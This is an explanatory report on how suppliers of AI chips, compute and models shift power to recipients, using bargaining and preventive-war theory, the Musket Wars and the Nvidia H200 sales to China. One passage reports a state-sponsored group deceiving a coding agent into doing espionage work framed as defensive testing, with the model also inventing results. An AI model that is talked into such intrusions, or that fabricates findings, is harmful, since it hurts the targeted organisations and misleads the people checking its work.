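# How suppliers of AI chips, computing power and models shift capability and bargaining power to those they supply

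## What suppliers provide and how supply becomes bargaining power

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build and run AI systems, hardly any of which could do the whole job alone. A state or firm that cannot make advanced chips or train a leading ("frontier") AI model can still gain much of the capability by getting chips, computing power or a finished model from a supplier. This can strengthen the recipient against its rivals, but it can also leave the recipient dependent on the supplier.

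A supplier here is anyone that provides chips, computing power or models, or a state that licenses others to provide them. The recipient is the developer, firm, armed force or state that gets them. A rival is anyone in competition or conflict with the recipient.

### From chip design to export licence

Nvidia and a few competitors design accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. Factories, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the chips using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Cloud operators such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install the chips in data centres and rent out their processing power, which the industry calls compute. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use compute to train models. Training produces a file of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with that file, suitable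 software and enough chips can run the model.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when the inputs it supplies materially enable the other's AI work. Many organisations are both upstream and downstream. OpenAI, for example, is downstream of the cloud providers that rent it computing power and upstream of every firm that builds on its models. The paper's map covers about 9,700 organisations and draws on more than 13,000 public documents, but it misses private agreements between firms.

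Buyers can choose from many more suppliers at some steps than at others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps on the index that competition authorities use, which squares each supplier's percentage market share and adds up the results. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Leading share | Index |
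|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one accelerator | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
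| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The model figure is the least certain because it comes from usage on one routing service, OpenRouter. Still, it is hard to dispute that buyers have a choice of models but very little choice of chips.

Liu and Yang (2025) point out in *International Power* that every state can interrupt trade, or threaten to, because it controls its borders and has authority over its firms. For AI, the most important power of this kind is American export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These determine which goods and technologies need a government licence before anyone ships them abroad, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country.

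Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS required licences for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries. It also required them for buyers anywhere if they or their ultimate parent company had headquarters in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and extended licensing to chips located in third countries but used remotely by Chinese companies. BIS shares this power with the Treasury and the National Security Council, which its announcement credited with writing the rule and directing its release (BIS, 2026).

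### Four forms of supply

Capability can change hands in four forms, and they differ in how much of it the recipient can lose again.

A buyer of AI chips owns the hardware. The designer, the factory or the licensing state can stop further deliveries at once, but chips already delivered keep working. Their advantage still fades, because accelerators depreciate quickly as more efficient generations replace them, as Marciniak notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Legal duties can also continue after the sale. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre that starts providing large amounts of compute to a Chinese company needs BIS authorisation even for chips it installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that breaks the rule risks penalties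 and the loss of future deliveries, but the rule does not disable its chips.

A customer that **rents computing power** owns no hardware. The cloud operator can end the service about as quickly as it can close an account, and a state with authority over the operator can order it to do so. The customer keeps what it has already produced, above all the weights of any model it has trained and copied to its own machines. Companies used to be able to get around controls on buying chips by renting computing power, and BIS gives this as the reason for the November rule. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing speed. BIS reviews applications case by case.

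With **hosted access**, the model stays on the supplier's servers. The customer sends in a task and gets back an answer, and the supplier can monitor, limit or end the service at any time. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. A customer that loses access keeps the answers and code it has already received, plus any software it built around the model. It may also have used the answers to train its own model to acquire part of the original's capability, which is called distillation.

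**Weights handed over.** A developer that gives a recipient the weights, or publishes them for anyone to download (an open-weight model), gives up nearly all of this control. It can withhold the next version and sue over breaches of its licence terms, but the recipient has a working model that it can alter and run for as long as it likes, and copies are almost impossible to recall. The recipient still needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), too many for any ordinary computer to run. American licensing of this form of supply has also weakened. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the November rule removed the entry that listed the weights of advanced models as a controlled item.

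### The recipient against its rival

Suppose a recipient, A, is in dispute with a rival, B, over territory. Fighting would harm both, so why would they fight instead of settling on roughly what the fight would have given them? Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) introduced the standard way of posing this question, treating war as a gamble in which both sides suffer losses whoever wins.

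Let the prize be worth 1. If the two sides fight, A takes all of it with probability p, B takes all of it with probability 1 − p, and each side pays a cost c. On average A gets p − c from fighting, so it will refuse any smaller share. B gets 1 − p − c on average. It will refuse any settlement that leaves it with less, which means A's share cannot go above p + c. A's share x must therefore satisfy

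p − c ≤ x ≤ p + c.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to a fight. Its width, 2c, is the total the two sides would waste by fighting. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for it at even odds. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off.

If c is 0.1 and p is 0.4, A can hope for a share between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose an outside supplier then provides chips or a model that raises A's chance of winning to 0.6. The range moves to 0.5–0.7, so the best settlement A could have had before is now the worst it has to accept. If the two sides always settled at the midpoint, A's share would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and B would lose a fifth of the prize without any fighting.

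Smaller amounts of supply may change nothing. In the version of the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*, the parties start from an existing division, and a party is dissatisfied only if it expects more from fighting than it already has. Suppose A holds 0.45. Supply that raises p from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts A's value for fighting from 0.3 to 0.4, which is still less than 0.45, so B can ignore any threat. A's demands become believable only once p passes 0.55. Beyond that point, Powell shows, a fully informed B does better to concede whatever A could expect to get by fighting, because B then keeps what the fight would have destroyed.

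The model rests on strong assumptions. Fearon assumes that the parties agree on p, do not seek out risk, and bargain over something they can divide finely. In practice, a rival can only estimate how much a shipment of chips has added to the recipient's strength. If each side in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no deal could satisfy both. A rival that expects more supply to follow might attack early, since the recipient cannot credibly promise to limit its demands later. The jump from 0.4 to 0.6 is only an illustration. Neither Fearon nor Powell writes about AI, and converting a number of accelerators into a probability of victory would take a lot of guesswork.

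### The recipient against its supplier

The recipient also has to agree terms with the supplier, and its bargaining power depends on its outside option, which is the best it can get if they fail to agree. Suppose the supply is worth 10 to the recipient, the next-best source is worth 7, and the money, time and performance lost in switching are worth 2. Without a deal, the recipient gets 7 − 2 = 5, so it will give up at most 10 − 5 = 5 to keep the supply. The supplier might ask for money, limits on how the recipient uses a model, or a change in the recipient's foreign policy.

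That ceiling of 5 is the sum of the supplier's lead in quality (10 − 7) and the switching cost (2), and a supplier can raise either. A cloud operator raises the switching cost when it gives developers free credits and builds its own model into software they already use. If the switching cost were 4 instead of 2, the ceiling would be 7. If there were no alternative, it would be 10. Marciniak reports that European competition authorities have named switching costs and poor compatibility between services as possible sources of lock-in.

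The lead in quality is partly measurable. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer who wanted help with an attack would probably find a smaller gap. For a recipient that cares about cyber operations, an open-weight model was then usable but clearly a second choice.

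The threat can also be more serious when a state makes it than when a firm does. Akimitsu's index for frontier models is low when he counts firms, but it rises to about 5,539 in 2026 (a provisional figure from part of the year) when he groups developers by country, because the United States and China produce nearly all the models. A customer that falls out with one American developer can switch to another, but it may lose access to all of them if it falls out with the American government. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the two countries also account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, so compute is no easier to find elsewhere.

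For inputs further upstream, losing supply is a greater danger than paying a high price. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by 1 per cent, but without gallium the chip could not be made at all. The United States is not the only government able to restrict supply. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

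A threat to cut supply works only if the recipient believes it, and carrying it out also costs the supplier. Suppose a chip company collects 4 from a recipient and could sell the same chips elsewhere for 3. Cutting off the recipient would cost the company 1, so the threat is believable if the company would gain more than 1 by doing so, for instance because other customers take note. If there is no other buyer, the cost is the full 4, and the recipient may well not believe the threat. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that demand across the compute supply chain often exceeds what suppliers can deliver. In such a market, a supplier can soon sell the withheld chips to another buyer, so carrying out a threat costs it little. States have a further advantage because the firms they regulate bear most of the lost revenue, though those firms can lobby against the order to cut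 supply.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the general principle in 1945. As Eichengreen summarises it, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. In AI hardware, a disruption would hurt companies in several countries. American chip designers and cloud companies rely on Asian factories, memory and assembly, and those factories rely on foreign equipment, so *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no actor is fully autonomous. But totals for all trade are a poor guide to any single input. Liu and Yang's measure of the power to threaten disruption, which Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes, gives China outsized influence over its trading partners and the United States less than the size of its economy would suggest, even though the dominant designer of AI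 chips has its headquarters in the United States.

### Cutting off and watching

Power can come from bargaining with a single customer or from holding a central position in a network that everyone uses. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that states can exploit a central position in two ways. A state with authority over a network hub can cut others off from the network, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through the hub. The paper calls this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everybody. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as using a network position to gain a bargaining advantage.

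Besides a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it use both powers. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send one another payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its allies agree, they can extract data from SWIFT and have a country's banks shut out of it. The United States could also monitor the internet, because so much traffic passes through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut another state out.

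In AI, a supplier's power to observe its customers and its power to cut them off vary across the four forms of supply. A developer that hosts a model can read customers' requests and end their service. A cloud operator knows who its customers are and how much compute they use. A chip seller learns little after delivery, though the November 2026 rule partly changes this. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' identity and ownership, and an exporter that cannot get enough information has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. Someone who publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with them.

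Farrell and Newman argued against an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence in such networks is mutual and that lopsided positions even out as new connections form. The history of SWIFT partly supports both views. In the 1970s the bank now called Citibank was promoting its own messaging system, and European and American competitors built SWIFT to avoid depending on it, but SWIFT then became the next hub. For AI, Farrell and Newman look right about chips, because one company makes the printing machines and one does most of the packaging. Their argument seems to fit models less well. They exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and open-weight models may come to fit that description.

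### From supply to capability

Supply helps a recipient only if it can use what it receives, and often it can't, or not quickly. According to Marciniak, training a frontier model takes large datasets, specialised staff and electricity as well as processors and access to cloud infrastructure. Electricity alone can delay a project for years. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for its grid connection, so a company may have the chips and the licences but not the power to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states can't train models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of staying at the front multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. They consider it feasible for these states to control where a model runs, on what data, and under whose rules.

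Two recipients of the same finished model can gain different amounts from it because their staff differ in skill and experience. Marciniak cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The less experienced agents improved most. The most skilled became only a little faster, and in some cases the quality of their work declined slightly.

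The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows the same thing in a conflict. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations after deceiving it into treating the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group contributed the software that directed the model and split the job into tasks. Independent analysts thought that this software and the volume of activity were new, since the hacking tools were mostly open source and unsophisticated. The model also invented results, so people had to check its findings by hand, and only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

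## The Musket Wars and the theory of arms supply

In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships began to visit the northern coast of New Zealand regularly. The Māori tribes there, including Ngāpuhi, could get muskets before the tribes further south could, in exchange for goods they had in abundance. They then took their muskets south on raids.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) draws on historians such as James Belich, Michael King and Ron Crosby to describe what followed. Earlier fighting between tribes had been occasional and local, usually for short periods in summer, and often killed few people. Now tribes with muskets tried to destroy, enslave or drive out neighbours who had none. Ngāpuhi, Waikato and Ngāti Toa each came to dominate part of the country. The Musket Wars lasted almost thirty years, and by some estimates the Māori population fell by more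 than a quarter.

The traders sold to more tribes than their first customers. Their ships landed where they liked, and whichever tribe lived nearest could get guns. As muskets spread, one-sided raids gave way to fighting between tribes that both had them, and some tribes looked for a new advantage in small cannon, European ships or European mercenaries. By the late 1830s most tribes had muskets and the large campaigns had mostly ended.

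Bas and Coe explain the timing of the northern tribes' attacks as preventive war, which one side starts to stop the other from growing stronger. The northerners could see that Europeans would soon trade elsewhere, so they attacked while they still had the advantage. Bas and Coe take the events from historians but infer the motive themselves, and they quote no chief who gave it. Other motives also fit the events. Muskets let attackers kill from a distance, and potatoes, which Europeans also brought, could feed a war party on a long march. Many rivalries were older than the guns, and Māori custom required a tribe to repay an injury (*utu*), so a newly armed tribe may simply have been avenging old injuries.

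Still, a southern tribe that expected to lose could have handed over land or tribute instead of fighting, so an easy victory doesn't by itself explain a war. Something must have made such deals hard to reach.

### Why an unarmed tribe could not buy peace

One answer is that the southerners could not credibly promise to keep paying once they had muskets too. This is a commitment problem, in which a side that is about to grow stronger cannot guarantee that it won't use its new strength to demand more.

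Suppose A expects supplies that will raise its chance of beating B from p to p' next period and keep it there. The prize is worth 1 in every period. A war would decide who gets it from then on, and would leave A worse off by c_A and B by c_B in every period. Both sides weight next period's benefits by a discount factor d. At d = 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10 in total.

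If B attacks at once, it expects 1 − p − c_B per period, so in total

(1 − p − c_B) / (1 − d).

If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize in this period. From the next period on, A can get p' − c_A by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 1 − p' + c_A. Waiting is therefore worth no more than

1 + d × (1 − p' + c_A) / (1 − d).

B attacks if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and cancelling gives the condition under which no peaceful deal can satisfy B:

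d × p' − p > c_B + d × c_A.

If p = 0.4, d = 0.9 and each side's costs are 0.1, attacking is worth 5 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.6, waiting can be worth up to 5.5 to B, so a deal is possible. If it is about to rise to 0.7, waiting is worth at most 4.6, and B attacks even if A offers everything it has. No deal is possible if A's chance is about to rise above roughly 0.66.

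Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If A climbed from 0.4 to 0.7 in three steps of 0.1, A could let B keep the whole prize for three periods instead of one. Waiting would be worth up to 5.6 to B, and peace would be possible again.

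### A weapon that may or may not arrive

No tribe knew when the next ship would land. Bas and Coe build this uncertainty into their model, which has four possible balances of power: neither side has the new weapon, only the first has it, only the second has it, or both do. In every period, a side without the weapon has some chance of getting it, which both sides know but cannot affect.

In the example that Bas and Coe match to the Māori case, a northern tribe has a 0.5 chance of winning if both sides or neither side has muskets, 0.9 if only the north has them, and 0.1 if only the south does. Suppose the north has just got muskets. It can attack now, or accept the whole prize until the south is armed and a smaller share afterwards. The table compares these options, using the same discount factor and costs as before. The first and last rows use Bas and Coe's numbers, and the middle row halves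 the first row's chance that the south gets muskets.

| North's chance of winning while it alone has muskets | Chance per period that the south gets them | Value to the north of attacking | Most the north can get by waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 8.1 | Peace |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 7.2 | Peace |

Bas and Coe conclude that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely to happen and durable. A weapon that would transform the balance of power may therefore not lead to war if the other side is unlikely to get it soon, and a weapon with a modest effect may not lead to war even if it is likely to spread fast. Durability matters because the declining side loses little from a shift that a newer weapon will soon reverse.

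Once both sides have the weapon, the model predicts peace, because neither has a further shift in power to fear. But in the Musket Wars, tribes that had muskets went on fighting one another. Bas and Coe suggest that the tribes had learned from the arrival of muskets to expect other new weapons, and cannon did follow. That may be right, but it makes the wars a weaker test of the model, because a war of almost any length would then fit.

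The chance of arrival can also grow over time, as when a state works towards its first nuclear weapon. The state that already has the weapon then does best to put off war until its rival is close to getting one, though it risks waiting too long. Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb test by about 1953, but it came in 1949. Others attribute American restraint to the state of its army, its small stock of bombs or its moral objections, and Bas and Coe concede that their model can't settle the matter. The model does show why the side that is catching up hides its progress, since a leader that could see exactly when the weapon was about to arrive would know when to strike.

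War can even come before either side has the weapon. In one of Bas and Coe's examples, one side has a 25 per cent chance of getting it in each period and the other only 1 per cent. The side with the 1 per cent chance attacks at once, although the two would have been at peace after either got the weapon. Their historical case is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon than Egypt. Some historians believe that Israel read Egyptian troop movements as the prelude to an attack on its nuclear programme and struck first. Bas and Coe acknowledge that other historians dispute this.

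### When a patron arms one side

Unlike the European traders, who wanted goods and had no stake in who won, many arms suppliers want their client to be stronger and would also like to avoid a war. Bas and Coe recommend that these suppliers change the flow of arms slowly, hide signs of coming changes and, if the rival has a patron of its own, match that patron's deliveries. Even talks about an arms package can provoke an attack by the side that stands to lose. A quarrel between patron and client can also provoke an attack, in this case by the client, which has reason to fight before the deliveries stop.

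Hiding an arms shipment can also lead to war through misjudgement, even without a commitment problem, because a rival that doesn't know about the shipment may demand more than the recipient will now accept.

Smith's *Arms Transfers and the Dynamics of Intervention* examines a client that relies on its patron to fight alongside it. If the client expects the patron to abandon it later, it may start a war now, while it can still count on help. Arms that the client can keep make it less dependent on the patron, so abandonment matters less and the client no longer has that reason to start a war early. On this argument, a patron that is about to lose interest should leave weapons behind.

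Whether arming one side also reduces the danger of misjudgement depends on which side is uncertain about the other's strength. In *Power transfers, military uncertainty, and war*, Spaniel (2020) studies a recipient that knows its own strength and a rival that has to guess it. Arms can make strong and weak recipients behave more alike, which leads the rival to make safer demands. The recipient then gains bargaining power, and war becomes less likely.

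In a made-up example, B thinks A is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. War costs each side 0.1 of the prize, so a weak A will accept 0.2 and a strong A will insist on 0.6. If B offers 0.6, it is sure to keep 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak and gets 0.2 from a war when A is strong, an average of 0.5. B therefore makes the lower offer, and the chance of war is one in two. Now a supplier sends A weapons that raise a weak A's chance of winning to 0.6 and a strong A's only to 0.75, because a strong A already had plenty. An offer of 0.65 satisfies either type and leaves B with 0.35, while an offer of 0.5, which only a weak A would accept, leaves B with an average of 0.325. B therefore offers 0.65, and there is no war.

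The example depends on the weapons helping a weak A more than a strong one. If only a strong, well-trained force could use them, the gap between the two would widen and B would have more reason to gamble.

Spaniel and Savun (2024), in *Less Is More?*, model aid that counteracts a recipient's decline when it is weakening relative to its enemy. The aid eases the commitment problem, as earlier models had found. But in many cases it also encourages the recipient to take greater risks in bargaining, which raises the chance of war through incomplete information. In some cases no feasible amount of aid reduces the probability of war to zero.

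The two results are compatible because a different party takes the risk in each model. In Spaniel's, the rival takes a risk because it is unsure how strong the recipient is, and the right weapons reduce that uncertainty. In Spaniel and Savun's, the recipient takes the risk, and it learns nothing new about its enemy from a shipment of weapons. A patron would need to know which situation it was in, which may be harder than choosing what to send.

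### Bargaining over weapons, and selling them to an enemy

If a coming shift in power threatens to cause war, the rising side could avert it by giving up some capabilities now, so that it cannot demand too much later. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) proves that when two fully informed sides can negotiate over the sources of their strength as well as over what they are disputing, no shift leads to war, however large or fast. Five naval powers gave up capabilities in this way under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited their fleets and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

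But the sources of strength are often hard to trade. Nobody can hand over experience or morale, and a first nuclear weapon can't be divided into smaller concessions. Much of what makes a state strong also makes it rich, so Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Two sides may also differ in patience, and a rising side that cares little about the future will not make big sacrifices now to secure it. Bas and Coe add that each side must be able to check that the other is keeping the agreement, which was difficult for the northern tribes because they could not watch every beach.

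Sometimes the supplier and the recipient are enemies. Before the First World War, Britain regarded Germany as a direct threat but still bought German steel, optical equipment and khaki dye for uniforms. Malizard and Pietri (2017) ask in *Trading Arms With the Enemy* when such trade is rational for both sides. In their model, two rivals divide their resources between ordinary production and weapons, which they use to win a share of a disputed prize. A sale can benefit both rivals if the seller makes better weapons and has a more productive civilian economy.

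Suppose the seller's gun costs 1 to make and is as effective as two of the buyer's, which cost 1 each. The seller will take anything above 1 and the buyer will pay anything up to 2, so they might settle on 1.5. The sale doesn't change the balance of power, because the buyer makes fewer guns and the seller makes more to replace those it sold. Each side saves resources for other uses, and the seller gains more because its civilian economy makes better use of them.

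This all assumes that both sides can adjust how many weapons they make. If their stocks are fixed, every gun sold weakens the seller, so it sells only if it values the money more than the share of the prize it loses. Malizard and Pietri also exempt weapons that the buyer could not make for itself, such as a nuclear bomb, which no number of machetes can offset. Saying that the buyer would build the weapon anyway is therefore a good defence of a sale only when it is true, and whether it is true of advanced AI chips is much disputed.

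### What this would mean for AI

Most AI supply should produce the slower kind of shift. A shipment of chips becomes military strength only after the recipient has found electricity, staff and uses for it, so the recipient's rivals have time to adjust and bargain. A sudden transfer of a finished model that far outperformed every other model would be more dangerous if the recipient already had the chips to run it.

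Smith's argument also applies to the form of supply. Hosted access to a model resembles a patron's promise to fight alongside its client, because the supplier can withdraw either one. A recipient that expects to lose access has a reason to press its claims early. It has much less reason to do so if it already holds chips and weights.

Export controls have two opposite effects in Bas and Coe's model. A leader that can slow its rival's supply has less to fear from waiting, as in the middle row of the table. But the rival then expects to fall further behind, and poor prospects made one side attack before either had the weapon. We can't tell from the model alone which effect would be larger. It is also unclear whether AI would make weak and strong recipients more alike, as Spaniel's peaceful result requires. AI assistance helped inexperienced customer-support agents most, but the hackers Anthropic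 caught in 2025 relied on software they had built themselves.

Two papers from 2026 apply the theory of preventive war to AI directly. Both are about states that might build a far more powerful AI than anyone else has, so their arguments extend to supply only where it could give the recipient a comparable lead.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that the United States gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across all forms of power and to keep doing so indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, so Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure it. Spending money to show good intentions would not work, because an aggressive state would willingly spend as much to be left alone until it was strong enough. Public promises are weak too, since a state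 that dominated all others would have little to fear from breaking them. It would be better to make the threatening uses impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with them. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure there were no secret systems.

Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because it would require reducing the harm from a nuclear counter-attack to a bearable level. A rival may share that doubt, or may doubt that the United States is on course to get the advantage or would use it to destroy anyone. Any of these doubts makes attacking less attractive to the rival. Patell and Guest add that writers who take preventive war seriously disagree enormously about how likely it is.

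Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry more about misjudgement. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two states could easily disagree about which is stronger. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer networks.

They also report Fearon's doubts that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence, as some analysts fear. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Others think spies would soon copy any advantage. In Bas and Coe's model, such copying would reassure the side that is behind but also give the leader more reason to act before its lead ran out. Rendall and colleagues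 warn that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, might make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

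## Nvidia chips for China, 2025 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. In 2025 it twice agreed to allow sales of weaker ones, and both times the Chinese government discouraged its own companies from buying them. The United States is China's main rival, so every licence it grants earns it money and influence but also strengthens a competitor.

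### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with limits on exports to China. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Chinese regulators steered state-backed organisations away from the chip, and many buyers cancelled their contracts (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). On its third-quarter earnings call, Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025 (Asianet Newsable, 2025, *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*).

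In December 2025, some weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent. BIS, the export-licensing agency, set out the terms in a rule published on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip. Now it would judge each application separately, for the H200 and for similar chips such as the MI325X made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions:

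- Sales to China could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export-compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent tester in the United States had to verify the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that entered the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

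TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for the US government to collect its share.

In January, China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. By May, the US government had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, the companies then pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

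American officials also approved far fewer chips than companies asked for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies requested 3.4 million AI chips and officials approved more than 879,000. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

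Deliveries came late and slowly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In November, Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

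Reuters's figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion divided by that many chips is $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, and Nvidia's China sales in the previous quarter were even smaller. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sales, or the stock was smaller than Reuters reported.

### The rule of 16 November and the end of shipments

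Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that these rentals supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. In Johor, a data-centre hub in Malaysia, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

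BIS restricted such rentals in its rule of 16 November, with a fairly low threshold of 12 million units. Regulators count units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 16,000 units, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 750 H200s.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or drop those customers. The rule exempts certain recommendation systems that online retailers and social media platforms run. It also exempts qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries where it tightened controls, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The first exemption could be hard to apply because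 Alibaba and ByteDance, which run such platforms, also build advanced AI models.

Businesses reacted within days. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based data-centre operator, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* relays reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, might have to delay its next model into 2027. Some Nvidia distributors reportedly went further than the rule and refused to supply anyone who rented any computing power to Chinese businesses.

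On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt may have had less effect than it seemed to. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

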